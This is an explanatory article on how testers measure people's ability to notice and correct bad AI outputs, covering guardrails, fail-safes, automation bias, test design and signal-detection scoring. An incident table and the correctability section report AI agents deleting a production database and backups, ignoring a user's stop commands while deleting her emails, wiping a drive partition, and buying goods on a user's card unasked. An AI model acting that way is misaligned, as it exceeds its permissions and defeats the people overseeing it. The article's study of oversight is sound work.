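# Testing how people recover from bad AI outputs: guardrails, fallbacks, fail-safes and correctability

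## What counts as recovering from a bad AI output?

Recovery from a bad AI output means a person notices something wrong in what an AI system has produced or done, and corrects, overrides or contains it before it does harm. Tests of recovery treat the person and the system as a human-AI team. Testers give the team a task, let the system produce unacceptable outputs, and record how the person responds. An output is unacceptable if it breaks a requirement the testers set before the test, such as a ban on false statements, certain ingredients or destructive commands. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from decades of research on pilots, plant operators and other trained people who supervise automatic equipment. People without such training now face the same problems when they use chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

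### A nut allergy and a recipe

Suppose a woman tells a meal-planning chatbot that she has a tree-nut allergy. Some time later, she asks it for a dessert to serve at the weekend, and it gives her a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour.

An early version of ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when Niszczota and Rybicka asked it for diets that left out allergens. It included almond milk in nut-free diets, according to the review *Large language models in clinical nutrition*. Another review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, reports allergens in 4 of 56 meals, apparently from the same study. *Keep It InMind* (2026), which examines the memory systems that supply an AI agent with facts about its user, describes a subtler failure. In one example, the underlying model applied a tree-nut allergy correctly when the allergy was included in its input. A memory system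 called xMemory answered the plain version of the question correctly but failed on an indirect one, because it did not apply the known allergy to the person asking. One example gives no error rate, but it shows that a system can have the right fact stored and still produce the wrong recipe.

To recover, the woman must be able to inspect the recipe before she eats, and she must notice that something is off. She must also work out what is wrong. If she removes the chopped almonds on top but keeps the almond flour, she has noticed a problem and acted, but she will still fall ill. She must decide to act instead of assuming that the app has taken care of the problem, and her correction must work and come in time. If she burns the macarons and throws them away, she avoids the harm without recovering, so testers need to record the steps as well as the outcome.

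The share of users who recover is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose 70% of users notice the almond flour, 80% of those who notice act on it, and 90% of those who act repair the recipe correctly. Out of 1,000 users, 700 notice, 560 act and 504 end up with a safe dessert. About half fail to recover, even though each rate is at least 70%. The steps don't need to be independent for this multiplication to work, because each rate applies only to the people who completed the previous step.

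By the same arithmetic, raising the noticing rate by ten points would increase recovery to 57.6%, while raising the repair rate by ten points, to 100%, would increase it only to 56%. This assumes that the other rates stay the same, and they may not. People who notice a bad output only because of a brighter warning may be less sure of themselves, and so act less often.

Even after a correct repair, new problems may follow. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audited clinical AI over sequences of decisions and compared two responses to an error: a bare rejection and a structured correction. A bare rejection led to a defensible recovery 15% of the time, and a structured correction 56%. Structured corrections resolved 73.6% of first errors, but only 39.6% of cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem within the next two checkpoints. In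 21.4% of cases, a new problem of that kind followed the repair. Annotators found few corrections that had introduced a risk themselves, so faulty corrections explain little of this. Similarly, a user avoiding nuts might get the almond flour removed from tonight's dessert and then find praline in tomorrow's.

Outside the laboratory, recovery has failed at each of these steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. Four of its categories cover what happens after an error.

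| Where recovery broke down | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed in time | 152 | A consultancy's report to an Australian government department contained invented references, which an outside academic found after publication |
| No time to act | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds |
| The attempt to stop or hand over failed | 42 | An agent went on deleting a user's emails while she sent it stop commands from her phone |
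| No repair was possible | 42 | An agent wiped a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |

One incident can fall into several categories, and the collection covers only failures that became public, which rarely include errors that someone caught quietly. The counts therefore cannot show how common each breakdown is in ordinary use.

The steps also make different demands on the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, self-control (a tired or drunk overseer lacks it) and the motivation to do the job properly. The allergic user is probably motivated enough, but she may not know that macarons contain almonds, or may be unable to change the shopping order if the app has already sent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye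 on AI*, likewise hold that intervention takes both understanding and control. They reserve the word "oversight" for a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to designated, trained people, so the term would not cover the allergic user, although she has to do the same work.

### Guardrail, fallback, fail-safe and correctability

A guardrail is an automated mechanism that blocks, alters or flags outputs before or as they reach the user. In the meal planner, it could be a filter that checks every ingredient list against the user's allergies and holds back any recipe that matches. When the filter works, the woman never learns that there was anything to recover from. If it has no entry for almond flour, the macaron recipe gets through and she has to catch the error herself. If she misses it too and eats the macarons, the output is an escape, meaning that it got past both the guardrail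 and the user and took effect. A filter that only flags recipes is a mixed case, because it helps only if she reads the flag and acts on it.

Official documents also use "guardrail" in other senses. In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) used it for the requirement itself, meaning what an application may and may not show the user. An application violates such a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. The second condition is useful for checking filters, because a filter that blocks every recipe keeps out nuts but also prevents the application from planning meals. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, uses the word more broadly still. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* is a set of eleven policy recommendations, ranging from labelling AI content to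 certifying autonomous systems.

A fallback is another way to do the task when the AI fails or someone switches it off. In the dessert example, it could be a cookbook, a call to a dietitian, or the woman's own memory of what she used to bake. A fallback doesn't detect errors, and it helps only if she can reach it at that moment and still knows how to use it. Someone who has let an app plan every meal for two years may be out of practice.

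A fail-safe is a design that puts a system in its least harmful state when the system fails. If the planner cannot reach its ingredient database, it could display a notice saying so instead of a recipe. HFES recommends that any AI system that could cause harm revert to a safe state when it fails to perform properly, and operate with less risk under uncertainty. The phrase "safe fallback states" in the same passage conflates fail-safes with fallbacks. Showing no recipe protects the woman from almonds but leaves her without a dessert, so it is a fail-safe with no fallback. The cookbook on her shelf is a fallback, but it does not stop the app from showing her the macarons.

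Fail-safes need a trigger, and many AI errors don't provide one. When a memory system fails to apply a user's allergy, the result is a fluent, confident recipe with no error message. Only the user can detect this kind of silent failure. NIST (2023) says in its AI Risk Management Framework that managing risk may require human intervention where an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

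Fail-safes also need a safe state to go to, and some tasks have none. Showing no recipe is harmless to most people, but riskier for a user with diabetes who has already injected insulin for the meal and has to eat soon. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an emergency line does harm if it goes silent when an output is uncertain. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists the outcomes organisations should aim for, asks them to demonstrate that a system "can fail safely". For tasks with no safe state, that means choosing the least bad state or making sure that a person can take over in time.

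Correctability is how far a user can edit, override, interrupt or undo what the system has done, in time for it to matter. A recipe on a screen is easy to correct because the woman can cross out a line or ask for another dessert. If the planner also orders the groceries, she can change the order only until the shop packs it. Once a guest has eaten the macarons, nothing she does in the app will help. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked an AI agent to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen, for about $31, on his card. They point out that an agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. Because an undo button cannot restore what an action has destroyed, they conclude that reversibility depends on what designers allow the agent to do.

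### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Some people fail to recover even though all the information they need is available. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it fails to report, despite evidence against it. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the woman sees almond flour in the list, knows that almonds are nuts, and bakes the macarons anyway because she set the app to "nut-free". An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not report it. For example, if the app normally shows a red symbol next to allergens, she might not read the list when no symbol appears, and so miss the almond flour.

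Testers need different material to provoke each type of error. Tests for errors of commission need wrong advice together with evidence against it. Tests for errors of omission need an aid that usually gives warnings but, on some trials, fails to give one when it should.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. According to HFES, people anchor on an AI recommendation and then look for information to agree or disagree with it, rather than deciding independently. A person asked for a second opinion has often already seen the AI's recommendation.

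Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, which covers both kinds of error, while under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. The woman under-relies if she throws out a safe cake recipe because it contains nutmeg, which is not a nut. In a badly designed test, under-reliance can look like vigilance, because a user who rejects every recipe also rejects every dangerous one. Testers therefore mix good outputs with the bad and count wrong rejections too. Gaube and colleagues rank three forms of oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is taking over when the system fails, followed by detecting errors. The most demanding is appropriate reliance, which means stepping in on bad outputs while leaving good ones alone.

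Reliance is what people do, whereas trust is an attitude, so one can exist without the other. The woman may say that she distrusts the app and still cook from it every night because she has no time to do anything else.

### Why a test of the model alone cannot show recovery

A test of the model alone sends it a set of prompts and counts the unacceptable outputs. The count shows how often people will have something to recover from, but not what they do next, which can reverse a comparison between two products. In an invented example, two meal planners each produce 1,000 recipes for allergic users. One makes 40 mistakes, all of which include the word "almonds", and users catch 90% of them, leaving 4 uncaught. The other makes only 20 mistakes, but they involve marzipan and frangipane, which are made with almonds, and users catch 30%, leaving 14. The second planner makes half as many mistakes,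 but users miss more than three times as many. A test that stops at the output couldn't rule out this result.

Results also change when people are part of the test. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' social and physical surroundings caused the problems, which researchers discovered only in the field. The report also warns that people may perform worse with an AI system than alone.

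The NIST pilot came closer to testing the case of the allergic user. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, which tested seven applications from five organisations and included a Meal Planner scenario. In an example that NIST published, one meal-planning application scored 6.30 out of 10 for risk on fixed prompts, one of which mentioned a nut allergy, and 2.80 in field sessions, where people used it to plan their own meals. Within the field sessions, the risk score was 2.03 based on users' questionnaire answers and 3.56 based on annotators' labels. Users and annotators answered different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors users missed, although missed errors would produce a gap like this. The questionnaire asked users whether the application had given them information that conflicted with their diet, and how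 likely they were to prepare the meal. Their answers record what they perceived and intended, so testers would still have to observe whether anyone took the almond flour off the shopping list.

Wang and colleagues add that, especially with agents, the same model can leave a user time to object in one product and none in another, depending on how much it does between the points where a person is involved. Agent safety benchmarks hold the user's role fixed, so their scores don't capture this difference. Wang and colleagues propose instead keeping the model and task the same, varying the set-up around them, and asking in each case whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure.

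Model tests are still necessary. They are cheap and easy to repeat, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer to catch. But when mistakes are rare, people can also get less practice at catching them and become less attentive. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that people are less ready to take over from a system that rarely fails. So a catch rate measured with last year's model may be wrong for this year's, even if the screen looks the same. The National Academies therefore call for tests with users before each software update, particularly when the update changes how people interact with the system.

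## How is a recovery test set up?

The main result of a recovery test is usually the catch rate, the share of unacceptable outputs shown to users that the users reject or correct. The test's design can make the same product look safe or dangerous, because the catch rate depends heavily on how many errors the testers plant, how visible those errors are, and what participants gain by checking.

### From a written requirement to a debrief

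One recovery test involved the trained proctors who review suspected cheating on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam used for university admissions and visas. An AI model analyses how candidates type and raises an alert when the rhythm suggests that they are copying a text instead of composing one. The proctors then watch the recording and uphold or reject the alert. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to recordings of candidates who had raised no suspicion, and mixed these recordings into the proctors' normal work.

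Testers first define what counts as unacceptable. For each of two rounds, Belzak and colleagues drew 170 sessions in which the model had raised no alert, proctors had found no misconduct and nobody had asked for a second review, so upholding an alert on any of them was a mistake. A meal-planner test needs equally firm rules. "No tree nuts" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers coconut or a chocolate bar whose label warns of traces. If testers settle such cases after seeing the results, they can unintentionally shift the catch rate.

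Participants should resemble the people who will use the product, and they need a task other than looking for errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that people who use a company's chatbot are usually trying to finish a task, not to judge whether its answers are true. Someone told to find the mistakes in ten recipes will read more closely than someone planning dinner for six.

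Testers then plant the errors, assign people to conditions and record each step towards recovery, not just the final decision. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. Logs of opened sources, edits and timings can supply some of the missing data. Testers must also keep logging after the user clicks "accept". *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes users who accept an output and then rewrite or delete it. If logging stopped at the click, testers would count each of these corrections as a miss.

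The last step is the debrief, which is necessary because planting errors means deceiving people. Testers can get consent without revealing the errors by saying in advance that they are withholding some details until the end. Warning participants that the AI can make mistakes may not spoil the test either. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a general warning did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Afterwards, testers should name every planted error and give the correct information, so that no participant leaves believing, for example, that macarons are safe for a guest with a nut allergy.

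The deception can also harm people outside the test. Belzak and colleagues protected exam candidates by using only finished sessions with certified scores. The proctors did not know about the experiment, and the paper mentions no consent, ethics review or debriefing for the proctors. Employees risk more than paid volunteers, because their employer may learn how often each one failed. Giving the employer only pooled results would reduce that risk.

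### The test grid and the unaided baseline

The basic design crosses two factors: whether the output is acceptable, and whether the guardrail is on. A further group does the same task without AI. For the meal planner, the conditions would measure the following:

| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable recipe | How many good recipes users reject | How many good recipes the filter or the user rejects |
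| Recipe with nuts | How many bad recipes users catch unaided by a filter | How many bad recipes get past both filter and user |
| No AI (baseline) | How often users serve nuts when they plan from a cookbook | Does not apply |

Comparing good and bad recipes within a column shows whether users can tell them apart or are just suspicious of all recipes. Comparing bad recipes across the two columns shows how much harm the guardrail prevents overall, as long as the testers insert the errors before the filter.

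That comparison mixes two effects, because the filter removes some errors and users may check less when they know it is there. To separate them, testers can include errors in both columns that the filter is certain to miss. Any difference in the catch rate for those errors comes from the users. The two columns for good recipes show the guardrail's drawbacks, which are wrongly blocked recipes and false alarms.

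The baseline shows whether the human-AI team does better than people did before. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise suggests comparing an AI-assisted group with one that uses the current method. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public used AI models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. These users did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. Without the group using ordinary resources, the testers could not have known that the AI had not helped.

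Testers should assign people to conditions at random and run the conditions at the same time. The Duolingo experiment instead compared two rounds that took place about five months apart and used different sessions. Proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts in the first round and 71% in the second, after Duolingo had told them to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Other changes between the rounds may account for part of the rise.

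The experiment also had no genuine alerts that the testers knew were correct. Rejections of genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%, so Belzak and colleagues could not tell whether the proctors were dismissing real cheating or catching more of the model's false alarms. They suggest using simulated or confirmed cheating in future. This would fill the acceptable row of the grid and show how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from proctors rejecting alerts more readily.

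### Planted errors and natural ones

The alternative to seeding is to let the AI make its own mistakes. Natural errors are realistic by definition, and some of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review use them. But someone has to check every output to find the errors, and any they miss are left out of the results. Participants may also see different errors, which makes their performance hard to compare. At a natural error rate of 1%, a test would need about 6,000 outputs to collect 60 errors.

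Seeding solves these problems but can make the errors too easy or too strange. In the Duolingo experiment, the fake alerts were attached to sessions that the detector had scored as very unlikely to involve copying. Real false alarms come from sessions that the detector flagged as unusual, and these may look odd to a proctor too. Proctors may therefore reject real false alarms less often than fake ones.

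A set of planted errors can also leave out important kinds of mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human readers may have different blind spots, but a test with only inserted mistakes cannot show whether they miss omissions too. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. One compromise is to replay real errors from a product's logs, so that the errors are realistic and every participant sees the same ones.

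### How often errors occur and whether users expect them

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but more often mistook healthy cells for cancerous ones. A user looking for one bad recipe among many good ones faces a similar task, although the students were not checking AI output.

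A realistic error rate gives testers few errors per hour to study, but a high one makes users more alert than they would be at home. Some experimenters vary the rate on purpose. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Users probably catch a larger share of errors when half the outputs are wrong than they would in a product that errs once in a hundred times.

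The practice round also matters. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images that participants had to label, but varied their share among the images that came with feedback. Raising the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the other images and increased false alarms. Similarly, a warm-up full of bad recipes could raise the catch rate in the main test.

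How noticeable the errors are is a separate choice from how often they occur. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a design method for spotting potential harms before development, separates how often users expect errors from how easily they can detect them. A test that makes errors both rarer and subtler cannot show which change lowered the catch rate. Obvious errors can also lower people's opinion of the system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI an average rating of about 56 when it missed people who were easy to see, and 70 to 73 when they were harder to see. An obvious error early in a session might therefore make users more alert to subtle errors later.

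Each participant's first error deserves its own analysis because the participant may already be suspicious when later errors appear. If each participant meets ten errors, this applies to nine of them. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helped with bathing fell when the robot began to make mistakes, then almost returned to its starting level although the mistakes continued. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that trust after a robot's failure depended on how much people had trusted it beforehand, not on the number of failures. Both studies measured trust, not whether people caught errors, so they cannot show whether vigilance changes in the same way. Testers can find out by varying the order of the errors and reporting the catch rate for each person's first error separately.

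Expectations also matter when people know that someone is checking their work. Ortmann Lee reports that the Duolingo proctors consistently scored above 90% on their routine accuracy checks, yet accepted half of the fake alerts. The mix of cases may explain the difference. If 95% of the alerts in a routine check are genuine, a proctor who accepts every alert scores 95%.

### Participants, pay and time pressure

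Many experiments recruit students or online crowd workers, who are cheaper and easier to find than practitioners. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that about half of the studies it reviews acknowledge the limits of using laypeople on tasks that do not match their expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where participants judged whether a tutor's praise was appropriate, novices relied on the AI too much and experts too little. A test with students could therefore overstate how often experts miss the AI's errors and fail to show their tendency to reject its good advice.

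Laboratory participants also risk little by being wrong. A crowd worker who approves a wrong diagnosis, for example, loses a few pence at most. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI and found that researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb without explaining the amount. Kaur and colleagues warn that money may replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive.

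Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why this matters with a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which costs effort. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Someone who wants the best expected payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

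P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 10p, a wrong one costs 10p, and the effort of checking feels like losing 2p. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If the reward and penalty were each £10, the term would shrink to 0.001 and the same person should do the checking. A low-stakes test can therefore find over-reliance that would be much weaker in a job where errors are expensive. Time pressure increases the term, because it makes the effort feel like a bigger loss.

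Holstein and colleagues compared three pay schemes with the same maximum payout in a test of 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. Under ordinary pay for correct answers, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task themselves 50.5% of the time. This fell to 13.0% when they could earn a bonus for solving any image correctly themselves, and to 19.9% when the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence.

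Accuracy barely changed: it was 64.3% under ordinary pay, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Participants also relied on the AI more than the acceptance rate showed, because they could choose to "solve" an image and then enter the AI's answer anyway. People with the general bonus did this 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% under ordinary pay. Testers who looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that the bonus had nearly eliminated over-reliance.

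### How many errors a test needs

If users catch all 60 seeded errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Users with a miss rate of p have a (1 − p)^60 chance of catching all 60 errors, and the limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%.

A shortcut called the 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer. When users miss none of n independent errors, the upper limit is about 3 divided by n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this rule, showing that users miss fewer than 1% of errors takes 300 errors with no misses, and showing that they miss fewer than 0.1% takes 3,000. One miss among 60 errors raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

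The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated trials by one person are not. Someone who reads every ingredient list will tend to keep catching errors, while someone who skims will tend to keep missing them. If one person catches 60 errors, the testers have learned a lot about that person but almost nothing about anyone else.

A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. With six people, ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 14%. If nobody misses anything, testers cannot estimate the correlation from the results and have to take a value from earlier studies. Belzak and colleagues handled the same problem with a statistical model that gives each proctor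 an individual tendency to reject alerts.

A recovery test also needs a variety of errors. If 60 people all see the same flawed macaron recipe, the result is 60 independent reactions to one mistake, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

Comparing two conditions takes even more errors. Testers need about 93 independent errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 390 in each. Tests also take longer when the error rate is realistic. If one recipe in 20 is bad, a test with 300 errors needs 6,000 recipes, or 200 hours of participants' time at two minutes per recipe.

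### A minefield simulation with coded users

Because tests with people are expensive, some researchers first simulate the people. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) did this in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, as part of work for the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. The scenario came from a SERC (2024) student challenge to find a fast and safe route through a minefield. In the simulation, a drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and either the human or the AI chooses which road a ground vehicle takes. The AI is faster than the human, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain.

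In the approver set-up, the AI recommends a route and the human can substitute a safer one if it takes at most 15% longer than the shortest. In the selector set-up, the human picks one of three routes the AI offers: the shortest, one over terrain that suits the AI's classifier, and one over terrain that suits the human's. Singh and Szajnfarber compared these and other arrangements with AI alone and with a baseline in which a human did all the classification. They measured performance by travel time and path length, and risk by mines hit and roads wrongly classified.

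The arrangement, the environment and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects. A larger map with the same density of mines changed how some arrangements compared with others, and the results of mixed teams did not always fall between those of AI alone and human alone. Testers therefore cannot estimate a team's results by averaging those of its members. Significance alone is weak evidence that these effects are large, because a simulation can be run enough times to make even small effects significant.

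*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, a presentation by Singh and Szajnfarber, gives figures for an earlier version of the test. The AI took one minute to assess a road, and the human expert took 30. An approver judged whether the AI's classification was confident enough and sent doubtful cases to the expert. AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per run, while the team with an approver took 101.8 minutes and hit none. Humans alone also hit none but took longer, although the presentation gives both 137 and 212 minutes for them.

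These simulations used coded rules in place of human operators. In the 2025 version, the simulated approver of road classifications became more lenient after each correct AI decision and 20% stricter after encountering a mine. The simulation shows what would happen if operators behaved this way, but not whether they do. A coded approver never gets bored, misreads a screen or approves a route because a commander is waiting. If the rule sends every doubtful case to an expert, the results cannot show what happens when a tired operator approves one instead.

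Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, treats such simulations more modestly, as a way to choose which arrangements to test with real people. It also reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between human and AI, which is a reason to vary trust in those tests.

### From one session to months of use

Tests with real people also have limits. A one-hour session captures first impressions, before users have learned where the system tends to fail or have stopped checking because it usually works. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for more long-term studies and for monitoring after release. They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with it.

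Updates make old test results unreliable. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI models are also sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests.

Seeding errors into everyday work, as Duolingo did, avoids several of these problems. The users are real, the error rate can stay low, and the test can run for months. Twenty reviewers who each receive one planted error a week would produce 300 trials in 15 weeks, although the correction for repeated trials would still apply. But if a reviewer misses an error, testers must be able to withdraw it before it takes effect. Duolingo could do this because the exams were already over. A hospital could not safely plant a wrong dose in a real patient's chart, so it would have to use simulated patients.

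## How is recovery scored?

Suppose a meal planner gives a user with a nut allergy 100 recipes, 20 of which contain nuts. She rejects 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 safe ones. The planner has no guardrail, so every bad recipe reaches her, and each one she accepts is an escape.

| | She rejects | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with nuts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe recipe | 8 | 72 | 80 |

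Her catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which leaves 8 escapes. Her false rejection rate, the share of acceptable outputs that she rejects, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since rejecting every recipe gives a catch rate of 100% and accepting every recipe gives a false rejection rate of zero.

Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The user handled 84 of the 100 recipes correctly, but someone who accepted all of them unread would get 80 right.

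Average accuracy can also improve while recovery stays the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. In two comparisons, explanations raised the share of cases that participants handled correctly by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations had made participants more likely to accept advice, which raised accuracy because much of the advice was right.

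### Skill and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell good outputs from bad ones and how readily they reject outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study how people detect errors in AI outputs, including unfair outputs. To test for unfairness, testers must choose a standard of fairness.

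In the theory's simplest version, each recipe arouses some amount of suspicion, and the user rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Recipes with nuts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some safe recipes look odd and some dangerous ones look ordinary. Her skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero she cannot tell the groups apart at all, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Her readiness to reject, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Testers calculate both from the two rates:

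d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. Since z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. The positive c means she is somewhat reluctant to reject. With only 20 bad recipes, the estimate of d′ is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.2, even if all her decisions are independent.

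Someone who rejects 60% of all recipes by rolling dice has the same catch rate as she does, but he also throws out 48 of the 80 safe recipes, and his d′ is zero. A user who rejects everything has no more skill than he does, but the formula can't score that user directly because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas to score people who check AI drafts, and handles rates of 0% and 100% by adding a half to each count and one to each total. With 20 bad recipes and 80 good ones, that correction gives the user who rejects everything a d′ of about −0.52, which wrongly suggests that the user is worse than chance. Testers should look at the raw rates whenever a user gives the same response every time.

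Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on what the mistakes cost. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best one. In simplified form, the user should reject a recipe when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad recipe as from a good one, where

β = (number of good outputs ÷ number of bad ones) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss).

With 80 safe recipes and 20 bad ones, the ideal threshold β is 4 if overlooking nuts is as bad as throwing out a safe recipe. The user's own threshold is about 2.2 (e raised to the power d′ × c), which would be ideal if overlooking nuts were about 1.8 times as bad. For an allergic person it is far worse than that. If it were 20 times as bad, a user with her skill should catch 97% of the bad recipes and reject 61% of the safe ones. The planner would then be nearly useless to her unless she became more skilled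 at telling safe recipes from bad ones or the planner improved.

The distinction also matters when testers judge a safety feature. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which three interventions each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups but generally failed to improve people's overall use of the AI's advice. A test that counted only the errors people caught could have scored all three as successes.

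### When the user answers before seeing the AI's answer

A person who accepts correct advice may have relied on the AI or may already have had the same answer. To tell these apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have participants answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. They calculate two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, among those where the user was first wrong and the AI was right.
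- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user holds firm, among those where the user was first right and the AI was wrong.

One experiment tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and held firm against wrong advice 71.87% of the time. A second group saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time and held firm 69.45% of the time. The increase in switching was borderline statistically significant, and the decrease in holding firm was not significant.

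Participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the AI told them. They kept their answer 71.87% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they followed wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants' first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, so they had little knowledge to judge the advice with.

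In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%, giving in to it in the other 20%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, so people had some skill at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but not much. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a "hit", whereas for Peh and colleagues a hit is correcting an error. The difference leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the threshold, c, so thresholds can't be compared between studies without checking which convention each one uses.

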